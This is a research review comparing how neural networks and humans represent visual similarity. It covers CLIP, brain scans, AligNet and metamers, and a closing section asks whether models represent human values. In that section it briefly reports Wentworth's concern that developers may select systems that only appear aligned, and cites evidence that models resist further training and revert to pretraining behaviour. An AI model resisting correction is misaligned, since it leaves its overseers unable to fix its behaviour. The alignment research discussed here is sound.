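Wang, Kay and colleagues (2023) made an influential case for captions in *Better models of human high-level visual cortex emerge from natural language supervision*. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a collection of brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. CLIP's image features predicted responses to new images substantially better than a network of the same design trained on ImageNet labels, explaining 79% of the variance in the best voxel. Much of the improvement came from scenes with people in them.

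CLIP had also learned from about 300 times as many images as the classifier, so Wang and colleagues compared models trained on more similar data. They concluded that language mattered more than the size and diversity of the dataset, but its advantage was smaller in this comparison. In *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a CLIP-style model with a self-supervised one trained on the same 15 million images. They reported that the CLIP-style model's advantage was mostly in areas that respond to bodies and faces. These conclusions are compatible, since language could matter more than dataset size and still affect only part of the visual cortex. In the survey of 224 models by Conwell, Prince and colleagues, image-only and image-text training led to similar encoding scores.

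### Evidence from stroke patients

Chen, Liu and colleagues compared three ResNet-50 networks: CLIP's image encoder, an ImageNet classifier and MoCo, which is self-supervised. CLIP matched human similarity judgements best, the classifier came second and MoCo last. In four sets of brain scans, including one of deaf people naming pictures in sign language, CLIP also explained some similarity structure in the later visual areas that the other two networks did not explain.

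If this extra part comes from language, it should weaken when a stroke damages the connection between visual and language areas. The researchers measured the condition of the nerve fibres linking the later visual areas to six language areas in 33 stroke patients. They also scanned the patients' brains while the patients judged whether 14 fruits and vegetables, pictured in grey, were typically red. For one connection, to the left angular gyrus, healthier fibres went with a closer match to CLIP (correlation 0.41) and a weaker match to MoCo (−0.51). There was no such relationship for the same connection on the right side, where the angular gyrus is less specialised for language.

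This evidence is unusually direct, because the damage alters the brain while the networks stay the same, but it is also fragile. Only one of the six connections gave a significant result (p = 0.02), and the researchers did not correct for testing six. Six independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 11% of the time. A search across the whole brain pointed to the same connection, but it used the same patients.

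Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with versions of CLIP and SimCLR trained on the same 15 million images. CLIP's advantage in healthy people then disappeared in two of the four sets of scans. In the patients, the correlation was 0.34 with the left connection and 0.18 with the right, a difference too small to mean much in a group of 33. They point out that this version of CLIP performed poorly, with 40.4% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 76.2% for the original, so the test may underestimate what captions contribute.

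If the result holds up, it suggests that language affects how adults represent what they see, either through signals from language areas during viewing or through gradual changes in the visual areas after a stroke. A network without language would then not quite match adult human representations, however well it learned from images. The effect need not be large. The preprint version, *Language modulates vision*, describes language as neither necessary nor sufficient for activity in these areas, because much of their organisation also appears in monkeys and in self-supervised networks.

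### Monkeys and text models

Text models can predict activity in the human visual cortex from captions alone. If this is because language has shaped human vision, the models should be much worse at predicting activity in an animal that has no language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 captioned photographs, scans of four people and electrode recordings from six macaques. The text models received the human-written captions, and the vision models received the photographs. The table gives the average encoding scores.

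| Brain region | Image-only models | Image-text models | Text-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, later visual areas | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque, later visual areas | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human, early visual areas | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early visual area (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

The text models predicted activity in the later visual areas of both species fairly well, and those that best predicted human activity also tended to best predict macaque activity (correlation 0.64). Training on captions did not help the vision models predict activity in these areas in either species. The researchers then used macaque activity, one image model and one text model together to predict human activity. Of the variance they could explain, 67% was shared between the macaques and at least one of the models. The image model alone accounted for 18% and the text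 model alone for 15%, so language does not seem to be the main difference between the two species.

Language may still play some role. The text models fell further behind the image models in macaques than in people, although this could reflect the different recording methods or the limited range of things the macaques had seen. The study also used fitted encoding scores, which can hide differences between models.

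The monkey result shows that human descriptions contain structure that is also present in a brain without language. This supports the reply that captions transmit similarities in the world and not only human conventions. But the text models had learned from human writing, so the result doesn't show that models can do without human data.

### What a description contains

In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) passed captions of scenes through a text model, MPNet, and compared the resulting similarity structure with the brain activity of eight people who had seen the scenes. Full captions matched the later visual areas better than lists of the objects in the scene, and better than the captions' nouns or verbs alone. Word order hardly mattered, since MPNet's representations of scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with those of the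 originals.

Other studies attribute more of the match to single words. *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes* (McMahon, Conwell and colleagues, 2024) reports that the match depends strongly on the nouns. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026), how well a language model's first layer matched the brain almost completely predicted how well its later layers did (correlation 0.97). The first layer does little to combine the words, so most of the match seems to come from naming what is in the scene. Doerig and colleagues' results suggest that information about which things occur together also contributes.

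Doerig and colleagues also trained two copies of a vision network on the same 48,000 photographs. One learned to predict MPNet's representation of each caption, and the other to list the object categories in the picture. The caption-trained copy matched the later visual areas better. It also did at least as well as 13 established models, including CLIP, all trained on more than a million images. Simkova and colleagues compared the same two kinds of network and found that caption training improved the match with human similarity judgements.

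This is a careful comparison between a rich human description and a sparse one, but both copies of the network depended on human judgement. The small number of photographs is also misleading, because MPNet had already learned from a large amount of text. It had also been trained to give similar representations to captions that different people wrote for the same photograph, so the caption-trained network's target already reflected which descriptions people treat as equivalent.

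The pictures in Simkova and colleagues' study may also favour caption training. An algorithm chose the 100 scenes to make the representations of their captions as varied as possible. The scenes therefore differ greatly in ways that captions express, and perhaps only slightly in other ways. But the caption-trained vision network fitted people's arrangements of the pictures better than MPNet's representations of the captions did, so the images evidently added information that the captions lacked.

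In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (July 2026), Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues asked whether the captions or the language model matters more for the match. They used six sets of captions for 906 scenes, one written by people and five by image-text models, and represented each set with five language models trained only on text. The best combinations of captions and language model predicted activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places only slightly less well than image networks did. Some of these combinations predicted human similarity judgements of 100 scenes better than every image network in the study, including CLIP.

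Machine-written captions generally did better than human captions, which were often short and less fluent. Averaging five human captions per picture removed most of the difference in predicting brain activity. The choice of language model had a more consistent effect. Models tuned for tasks such as finding texts with similar meanings matched both brain activity and similarity judgements better than models that only predict the next word.

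The match therefore doesn't depend on a person having written each caption. But the captioning models learned from human descriptions, and tuning a language model to recognise similar meanings brings in human judgements of similarity almost directly. The study is good evidence that people judge scenes mostly by their content, but weaker evidence about whether a network could learn the same structure from images alone.

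Most of this research, including the work of Wang and colleagues and the human half of the monkey study, uses the same brain scans of at most eight people. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies that scanned different people.

### The same images with and without captions

To isolate the effect of captions, *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO (an earlier relative of DINOv3) on the same 10 million images but gave captions only to CLIP. Both networks used the same transformer design and made the same number of passes through the images. With a linear probe, they were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), but CLIP was much better at telling apart models of car (74.7% against 54.1%) and species of bird (52.3% against 43.0%).

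Liu and colleagues then looked for pairs of images that one network placed close together and the other placed far apart. CLIP tended to group images that contained the same kind of object or the same written words, even when their styles differed. DINO tended to group images with similar colours and styles. So captions changed which similarities dominated the representation, although the two networks were equally good at recognising broad categories.

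Liu and colleagues did not compare the networks with human similarity judgements. People judge the THINGS objects mostly by meaning, so CLIP would probably match their judgements better without any fitting. A linear probe might reduce CLIP's advantage considerably by giving less weight to colour and style.

*The perceptual primacy of feeling* compared nine models with human ratings of feelings rather than similarity. All nine were trained on the same 15 million images, some with captions, some with self-supervision and some with both. Models trained with captions predicted people's emotional responses to pictures better than purely self-supervised ones did.

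The benefit of captions also depends on their quality. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues found in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* that CLIP outperformed image-only training on new recognition tasks when the dataset was large and its captions were descriptive and consistent. The text in these experiments can range from careful descriptions to loosely related phrases from web pages, so a small effect in one study doesn't rule out a larger one with better text.

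### Video from infants' head cameras

Even a network trained without text usually learns from pictures that somebody composed. Video from a camera on an infant's head avoids this. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used recordings from three children and was the first to show that a general self-supervised method could learn high-level visual categories from such video.

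Orhan and Lake later trained networks on 200 hours of video from one child, recorded over two years, which is about 17 days of experience at 12 waking hours a day. Without labels or captions, the best networks learned broad categories and averaged 70% of the performance of a strong ImageNet-trained model on a range of visual tasks. Better methods may narrow the gap. In *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024), Orhan, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on video clips learned more accurate and robust representations of objects than models trained on still images from the same recordings. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) also provides more data, with 868 hours of higher-quality video.

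These results show that broad visual categories can emerge without captions, labels or deliberately chosen photographs. Researchers have still done little testing of how closely such networks match human similarity judgements. The 70% figure measures task performance, which is a poor guide to agreement with people about similarity.

Head-camera video is a selective sample of the world too, because the child decides where to look and what to pick up. O'Doherty (2025) describes the idea that infants create the views that best help them learn. Most of what the child sees at home was also made by people for people. But human vision develops from this kind of experience, so if a network trained on it matched people well, that would support the view that shared visual experience explains the match.

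*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports Jeffrey Bowers's objection that these models learn too differently from children to support conclusions about cognition. The objection is a serious problem for claims about how children learn, but it matters less for whether the video contains the information at all.

Adding speech to the video reintroduces language, but speech is less closely tied to the images than captions are. A parent may talk about lunch while the child looks at the cat. O'Doherty cites a study in which a network learned to match some words with images from only 1% of one toddler's experience. But *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes that current image-text models trained on selected web data fail to generalise to recordings like these, where speech and images are only loosely related. CLIP's success therefore depends partly on people having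 written text for particular pictures.

### An experiment that would decide

Researchers have separated the effect of captions from the effects of network design and training images, but mostly in tests of recognition or brain activity. They have not separated the effect of the photographer's choices from that of the variety of the images. Video from one child shows few homes and animals, so if a network trained on it matches people poorly, the cause could be that narrow range rather than the lack of chosen photographs. The DINOv3 copies trained on satellite and cell images present a similar problem, because the subjects of those images also differ from those of ordinary photographs.

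A decisive experiment would independently vary whether the images have captions and whether people composed them. Researchers would train one network design on two image collections of equal size that show a similar range of objects and places. One would contain photographs that people composed, and the other would contain frames from cameras that record at random times and in random directions. Researchers would train on each collection with and without captions, then test the four networks on the odd-one-out task, both zero-shot and after a linear probe. The test would need pictures from both sources, because the THINGS photographs show nameable objects and could favour networks trained on similar pictures.

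If good learners converge on the structure of the world, the network trained with neither captions nor composed photographs should match human judgements nearly as well as the other three, and the gap should shrink as all four receive more data. If the match depends on human choices, the gap should persist, and comparing the network that has only captions with the one that has only composed photographs would show which matters more. If the gap appears zero-shot but disappears after a probe is fitted, that would mean human choices affect which similarities dominate, but not which ones a network can learn.

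A persistent benefit from captions could have two explanations. Captions might help a network learn about the world, or they might only bring it closer to the adults who judge similarity, because language has shaped how those adults perceive things. The second explanation would be more likely if captions improved the same networks' match with adults but not with monkeys or with infants who cannot yet name what they see.

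## Where people and models judge similarity differently

Even the networks whose similarity judgments best match people's differ from them on some kinds of comparison, and the explanations for the match predict different kinds of disagreement. If networks and people are both learning the structure of the world, the differences should be errors that shrink with better training. If the match only looks so close because the networks are tested on ordinary photographs, large differences should appear on unusual images.

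### Broad categories

A score on THINGS mixes easy and hard comparisons, so it doesn't show which ones a network gets wrong. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) separates them with a test called Levels, which uses three kinds of triplet made from ImageNet photographs. A class-boundary triplet has two pictures from one category and one from another, such as two teapots and a dog. A fine-grained triplet has three pictures from the same category. A coarse-grained triplet has pictures from three different categories, such as a dog, a fish and a lorry. Five people answered each triplet, and a network is correct if it gives their majority answer.

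The table shows the range of scores for seven networks, before and after a further training procedure called AligNet. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Kind of triplet | Before AligNet (%) | After AligNet (%) | One person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-boundary | 70.4–93.7 | 93.1–94.2 | 89.2 |
| Fine-grained | 40.8–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Coarse-grained | 35.5–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |

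On coarse-grained triplets, the worst of the unmodified networks barely beat the 33% expected from guessing. One ImageNet classifier placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Larger networks did no better. Of three ImageNet classifiers with the same design, the smallest scored 40.1% and the largest 35.5%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that networks capture relations between closely related things but not between broad categories. However, most unmodified networks also did poorly on fine-grained triplets. The networks seem good at telling categories apart, as recognition requires, but much worse at judging degrees of similarity within a category or between distant categories.

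Two comparisons in the supplement by Muttenthaler and colleagues are relevant to why people and models judge similarity differently. The first tested EcoSet, an image collection meant to produce more human-like networks. Three of four network designs did better on coarse-grained triplets when trained on EcoSet instead of ImageNet, but three of four did worse on class-boundary triplets. The test pictures come from ImageNet, which may favour networks trained on it. In the second comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, gave the majority answer on 61.3% of coarse-grained triplets, about as often as one person does. Evidently, a model trained on language as well as images can get close to human agreement without AligNet.

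### How AligNet works

AligNet uses a limited amount of human data to label a much larger number of pictures. It has three steps.

The researchers first built a teacher from SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, by fitting a linear map from its representations to the human answers on THINGS. They fitted the map to estimated probabilities of each answer, so that the teacher would spread its probability across answers when people disagreed about a triplet. A penalty on the map helped preserve which images were close neighbours. The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

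In the second step, the teacher labelled new data without human judgements. The researchers used its representations to sort ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures into 500 clusters. They then drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probability that each picture was the odd one out.

In the third step, a student network learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. With $t_{sk}$ for the teacher's probability that picture $k$ is the odd one out in triplet $s$, and $q_{sk}$ for the student's, training reduces

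$$L=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{3}t_{sk}\log\frac{t_{sk}}{q_{sk}}+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$$

where $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $\theta$ the student's weights and $\theta^*$ their values before this training. The first term is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. The second keeps the weights near their old values, which preserves most of what the student learned earlier. Suppose the student gives the candelabra, the cat and the dog probabilities of 0.46, 0.28 and 0.25, and the teacher gives them 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The first term is then about 0.44, and training reduces it by making the cat and the dog more similar relative to the candelabra.

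The students' scores on coarse-grained triplets rose above the human agreement rate of 61.9%. A network that always gives the majority answer outscores a typical person, so the higher scores don't mean the students understand similarity better than people do.

### What the need for AligNet implies

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested parts of the procedure separately. In one comparison, the student learned from SigLIP without the map fitted to human answers. In another, they left the network unchanged and fitted only a linear map to its own representations. The table gives scores on coarse-grained triplets.

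| Network | Unmodified (%) | Teacher without human data (%) | Linear map only (%) | Full AligNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier (ViT-B) | 36.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| DINOv1, trained on ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |

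CapPa, SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from much larger collections than ImageNet, and the linear map worked nearly as well for them as the full procedure. Their representations already contained the information needed for broad human groupings, but it had too little influence on the distances between images. The map helped the ImageNet classifier much less, so that network either lacked the information or held it in a form that a linear map cannot extract. Nearly two thirds of the classifier's improvement came from imitating SigLIP without any human triplets, so not all of AligNet's gains come from human similarity judgements.

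AligNet also improved performance on other tasks. When networks had to learn categories from one labelled example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The networks' uncertainty also came to resemble people's. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

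These gains give some support to the view that good learners converge on the structure of the world. If grouping lizards with other animals helps a network generalise, the grouping is probably more than a human convention, although some of the gain may come from having a strong teacher. But ordinary training had not made such groupings prominent, probably because a classifier can place lizards close to leaves without penalty as long as it can still tell them apart.

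### Similarity depends on context

In 1977, Tversky argued against treating similarity as distance, citing evidence that people's similarity judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. For example, people in his experiments preferred to say that North Korea was similar to China than that China was similar to North Korea. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this preference. It also doesn't depend on context, so a network gives pictures of a cat and a dog the same similarity whether they are shown with a picture of a candelabra or a wolf.

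In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can still predict human judgements well if the importance of each dimension changes with the context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* applies this idea to image networks. With $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the representations of two images and $c$ for a context image, the similarity becomes

$$s_{ij\mid c}=x_i^\top A_c\,x_j$$

A small network computes the matrix $A_c$ from the context image. The matrix increases the influence of some directions in the space and reduces the influence of others.

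One of the paper's examples has a dog, a horse pulling a cart, and a canoe. Suppose the space has two dimensions, animal and vehicle, with the dog at $(1,0)$, the horse and cart at $(0.6,0.8)$ and the canoe at $(0,1)$. Without context, the horse and cart have a similarity of 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. Now suppose the context is a picture of a deer, and $A_c$ doubles the weight of the animal dimension and halves that of the vehicle dimension. The similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, so the canoe is the odd one out. In the paper's experiment, the human participant also chose the canoe when the context was a deer.

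The researchers tested the method on about 126,000 trials from an existing dataset. Compared with a linear map fitted to the same data without context, adding context raised accuracy from 59.0% to 65.7% for DINOv2, and from 59.8% to 68.7% for the version of DINOv2 trained with AligNet. AligNet evidently doesn't remove the problem, because it still gives every image a fixed position.

The size of the gain is hard to interpret, though, because no participant did this exact task. Participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The researchers combined those two with one of the six rejected pictures and counted the rejected picture as the odd one out. The correct answer is therefore always a picture the participant found less similar to the central one, which only the context-sensitive model receives. Some of that model's advantage may come from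 detecting which picture least resembles the central picture, rather than from judging the similarity of the other two as people would. The new similarity measure is also still symmetric, so it doesn't address Tversky's other finding.

### Images that only the network recognises

Similarity tests usually measure whether a network separates pictures that people find different. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, instead tested which images a network treats as the same. They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels until one layer of the network responded almost exactly as it did to a chosen photograph. The resulting image, called a model metamer, differs physically from the photograph, but the later layers also respond alike to both, and the network assigns them to the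 same category.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise those made from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Those made from late layers often looked like noise, and accuracy fell nearly to chance. This happened with all ten standard object-recognition networks in the study, including five trained on larger datasets, and with self-supervised networks such as SimCLR. People similarly struggled to recognise sounds made from the late layers of speech-recognition networks.

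A network can closely match human similarity judgements on ordinary photographs and still differ from people on other images, because photographs are a tiny fraction of possible images. Suppose each image has two properties, $u$ and $v$, and $v$ is close to zero in every photograph. A person notices both, but a network responds only to $u$. The person and the network will give nearly the same similarities for any set of photographs. But the network will treat an image with $v=100$ as identical to a photograph with the same $u$, while the person may see only noise.

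How well a network predicts brain activity does not reliably show whether it judges similarity as people do. Feather and colleagues studied metamers, which are images generated to produce nearly the same activity in a network as a natural image. Across 26 vision networks, they found no significant relationship between how well a network predicted brain activity and how recognisable its metamers were to people, once they corrected for testing several brain areas.

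Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise metamers generated from a network's late layers, and the metamers they recognised more often were also easier for people. The failures therefore come largely from quirks of individual networks rather than from something that all networks share and people lack. This fits Chen and Bonner's finding that the dimensions networks share are the most brain-like. It also counts against any claim that whole networks converge, because networks trained on photographs can still respond differently to other images.

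In adversarial training, a network also learns from images with tiny changes designed to make it give the wrong answer. This made metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise, though late-layer metamers were still harder than photographs. People might have such quirks too, but nobody can measure a brain in enough detail to generate its metamers. Feather and colleagues argue that such quirks are at least avoidable, because changes in training reduced them.

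Networks also make the reverse error, responding strongly to changes that people barely notice. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) altered photographs along directions taken from the texture statistics of a network's layers, and adjusted the size of each change according to whether the participant could see it. People were less sensitive to changes based on early layers than to those based on late ones. The researchers suggest that the network matches people worse in early visual processing. This finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the metamer results, where the late layers did worst, because the tests measure different things. Kamao and colleagues tested whether people could see changes that affect the network's response, whereas Feather and colleagues tested whether people could still name an object after changes that barely affect it.

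### Important features can be nearly invisible

Similarity scores give the most weight to whatever varies most in a representation, which may not be what the network relies on most. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that learned two tasks from a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy task was to report one of the digits, and the hard task was to determine whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, so both mattered equally to their output. Yet in the last layer before the output, the answer to the easy task explained over 50% of the variance, and the answer to the hard task explained about 5%.

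Squared distances grow in proportion to variance, so the squared distance between two inputs that differ only in the easy feature is about ten times that between two that differ only in the hard one. In RSA, a network that did both tasks looked very similar to one that did only the easy task and very different from one that did only the hard task. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look particularly similar to one another.

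Part of the bias arises because networks tend to learn simple and common features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the representation. Teaching the hard task first reduced this bias. Networks can also compute a complicated feature in several ways that produce different patterns of activity, which spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions.

These were artificial tasks, but a similar bias could explain why CLIP-style models contain broad human categories that have little effect on their similarities. The bias also means that models and people can share an ability despite a low similarity score, and that a high score may reflect only agreement about simple features. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate correctly with encrypted data even though the patterns inside the machine show no visible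 relation to what they represent.

### The same output from different internals

Two networks can also produce identical outputs in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the output of every internal unit can be displayed as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting. The other was trained by stochastic gradient descent to copy the same picture.

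The bred network was built from orderly parts, while the conventionally trained one had what the researchers call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, like a program that repeats the same code in many places. "Entangled" means unrelated concepts interfere with each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees behind the person. Varying single weights changed the skull in much more meaningful ways in the bred network than in the trained one.

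The researchers hypothesise that large models may have the same defect, which could hurt their ability to generalise and keep learning, but the evidence so far comes from tiny networks that each learned one picture. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found something closer to the opposite in another artificial setting. Transformers trained to predict sequences generated by several independent processes represented each process separately, even when they had enough dimensions to represent all the combinations jointly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an extra training term that encourages orderly internal patterns like those in Picbreeder networks. Training with this term would help test whether such order improves learning.

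The skull example shows that matching behaviour is weak evidence of matching internal representations, even if most large models turn out to be orderly. Mahner and colleagues found a milder case in VGG-16, which often chose the same odd one out as people but relied on different dimensions.

### Whose judgement?

"Human judgement" in these studies is usually an average over a particular group. For Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers aged 18 to 50 through the website Prolific and kept the data of 473 people, whose average age was 32. They excluded 19 others for failing too many check questions, which used triplets that everyone in a pilot study had agreed on. Most of those 19 were probably not paying attention, but the rule would also exclude someone who consistently grouped things in an unusual way.

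People often disagree with each other on the harder questions. Participants agreed with the majority of the others on only 61.9% of coarse-grained triplets. In the study by Simkova and colleagues, arrangements of pictures and captions matched each other much more closely when averaged across people than they did for individuals. Some of this disagreement is random error, but people's consistency on repeated THINGS triplets suggests that much of it reflects stable differences between individuals.

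Averaging people's judgements treats the differences between them as noise. Suppose 60% of people always group certain birds by species and the other 40% always group them by pose. A network that always groups by species scores 60%, which is the noise ceiling, even though it always disagrees with the other 40% of people. AligNet's use of probabilities only partly solves this. A probability of 0.6 could mean that everyone is unsure or that two groups firmly disagree, and the student network learns the same thing in both cases.

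There is much less evidence about cultural differences, and most of it concerns simple perception, such as how Russian speakers distinguish shades of blue or how members of a Cree community perceive the orientation of lines. These findings don't show how people in different cultures would group animals, tools or food. THINGS and Levels cannot show this either, because the THINGS categories follow American English vocabulary and Levels included only fluent English speakers.

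Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of similarity may vary between individuals and cultures. This variation matters more when researchers use the judgements to train networks as well as to test them. AligNet made networks with different designs and training histories much more similar to one another, so if developers adopted it widely, the judgements of one group of participants could shape many models.

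## Whether human values are represented in the same way

Whether models represent what people consider good is a separate question from whether they represent what people consider similar. The question covers three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a model can predict what people approve of. A stronger claim is that the model's representation space has a direction that runs from things people condemn to things they approve of. The strongest is that the model itself chooses what people would want it to choose.

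A model could predict what people would approve of through a complicated calculation that doesn't correspond to any single direction in its representations. It could also have a clear approval direction that has little influence on what it does, just as a fraudster can know what his victims would object to and do it anyway.

Some explanations for agreement about similarity extend to values better than others. Text is full of praise and blame, so models that absorb human judgement from their training data should absorb moral judgement too. Natural images contain much less moral judgement. For example, a photograph of someone handing over a wallet could show a gift or a robbery. Another explanation is that good learners converge on the structure of the world, but this would lead them to converge on values only if values are part of that structure.

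### The hopeful case

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is closely related to the Platonic representation hypothesis. Here, an abstraction is a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. For example, a tree's height might matter to someone on the next hill, but the exact position of each of its molecules doesn't. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth says that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on roughly the same ones.

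*Natural Latents* (2025) makes the idea more precise. A natural latent $\Lambda$ of two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, accounts for everything they have in common:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Either part alone must also be enough to determine $\Lambda$. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container roughly meets these conditions. It can be measured from either half of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one half provide almost no further information about those in the other. The paper argues that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that two agents with different models of the world can translate a concept between them.

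In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth applies the hypothesis to human values. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body could predict everything that person would approve of, but no part of it would be labelled as the person's values. A molecular simulation of a tree would likewise have no part labelled "tree", yet neural networks trained to predict data about trees often represent "tree" in a simple way, such as a single direction. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction. He expects people to have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, and gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction will develop a simple representation of human values.

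The next step is to train such a network on human feedback. Feedback is always an imperfect proxy for what people want, and a network that fits it exactly will learn its flaws. But if the network already has a simple representation of human values, using that representation may be the easiest way to fit noisy feedback. For this to work, the feedback must be good enough to point to human values, but too noisy for the network to learn how people's ratings differ from their values. Wentworth accepts that there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He gives this step a 10% to 20% chance of working if the earlier one does, and the whole path about a 10% chance. He mainly worries that developers will end up selecting systems that only appear to work.

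Wentworth's doubt is therefore mostly about whether a model that represents human values will also prefer them. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) is more optimistic about language models, because learning to predict text teaches them how people judge one another. On this view, later training mostly selects among tendencies the model already has. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites related evidence that models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour they learned from their original text. This supports the idea that the original text matters, but reverting to that behaviour helps only if the tendencies in the text are good.

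### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, tested the claim about direction. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed a representation of each question with a version of BERT. Principal component analysis then gave the direction $m$ along which the verbs varied most. Any other phrase with representation $u$ gets the score

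$$\text{score}(u)=u^\top m$$

which the researchers rescaled so that "killing people" scored −1.

The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with yes-or-no answers from 29 students and 0.79 with those from 234 people recruited online. In the table, a human score of 1 means everyone said yes to the action, and −1 means everyone said no.

| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
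| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT's direction evidently captures some context, since it separates killing time from killing people. It also identified the more acceptable statement in 84% of 966 contrasting pairs from another dataset.

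But the researchers found this direction by using verbs that earlier work had identified as clearly positive, neutral or negative. When they picked verbs at random, the main direction correlated only moderately with human answers or not at all. Even with the chosen verbs, it explained only about a quarter of the variation between them. BERT therefore contains information about approval, but finding it requires knowing roughly which actions are good and bad.

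### Moral directions in newer models

Several 2026 studies look for finer moral structure, mostly using moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives a direction for each of these five categories in 14 language models. The loyalty direction, for example, is the average representation of scenarios about loyalty minus the average representation of other scenarios. The paper then tests whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty lie further along this direction.

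In all seven models trained only to predict text, all five directions separated the posts better than chance. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure comes from this first stage of training and that later training only modifies it. But the separation was often weak. At the best layer, the gap between labelled posts and posts about ordinary social norms ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, and picking the best layer inflates these figures somewhat.

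*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained linear probes on three small models for the five moral foundations and liberty. The six resulting directions were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 in the main comparison, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Moral foundations theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The directions showed no sign of this grouping, but with only six categories the test could not have given a significant result.

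Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction the probe found for each dilemma was partly a combination of the directions for the two categories in conflict, but most of it was specific to that conflict. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the models represent the tension between the two concerns rather than a final judgement.

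Neither study directly tests the claim about direction, because their directions mostly track subject matter. A probe that separates sentences about loyalty from neutral ones can give the same score to keeping a promise to a friend and breaking it. BERT's direction separates good from bad, but it may reflect what people like and dislike in general rather than morality specifically.

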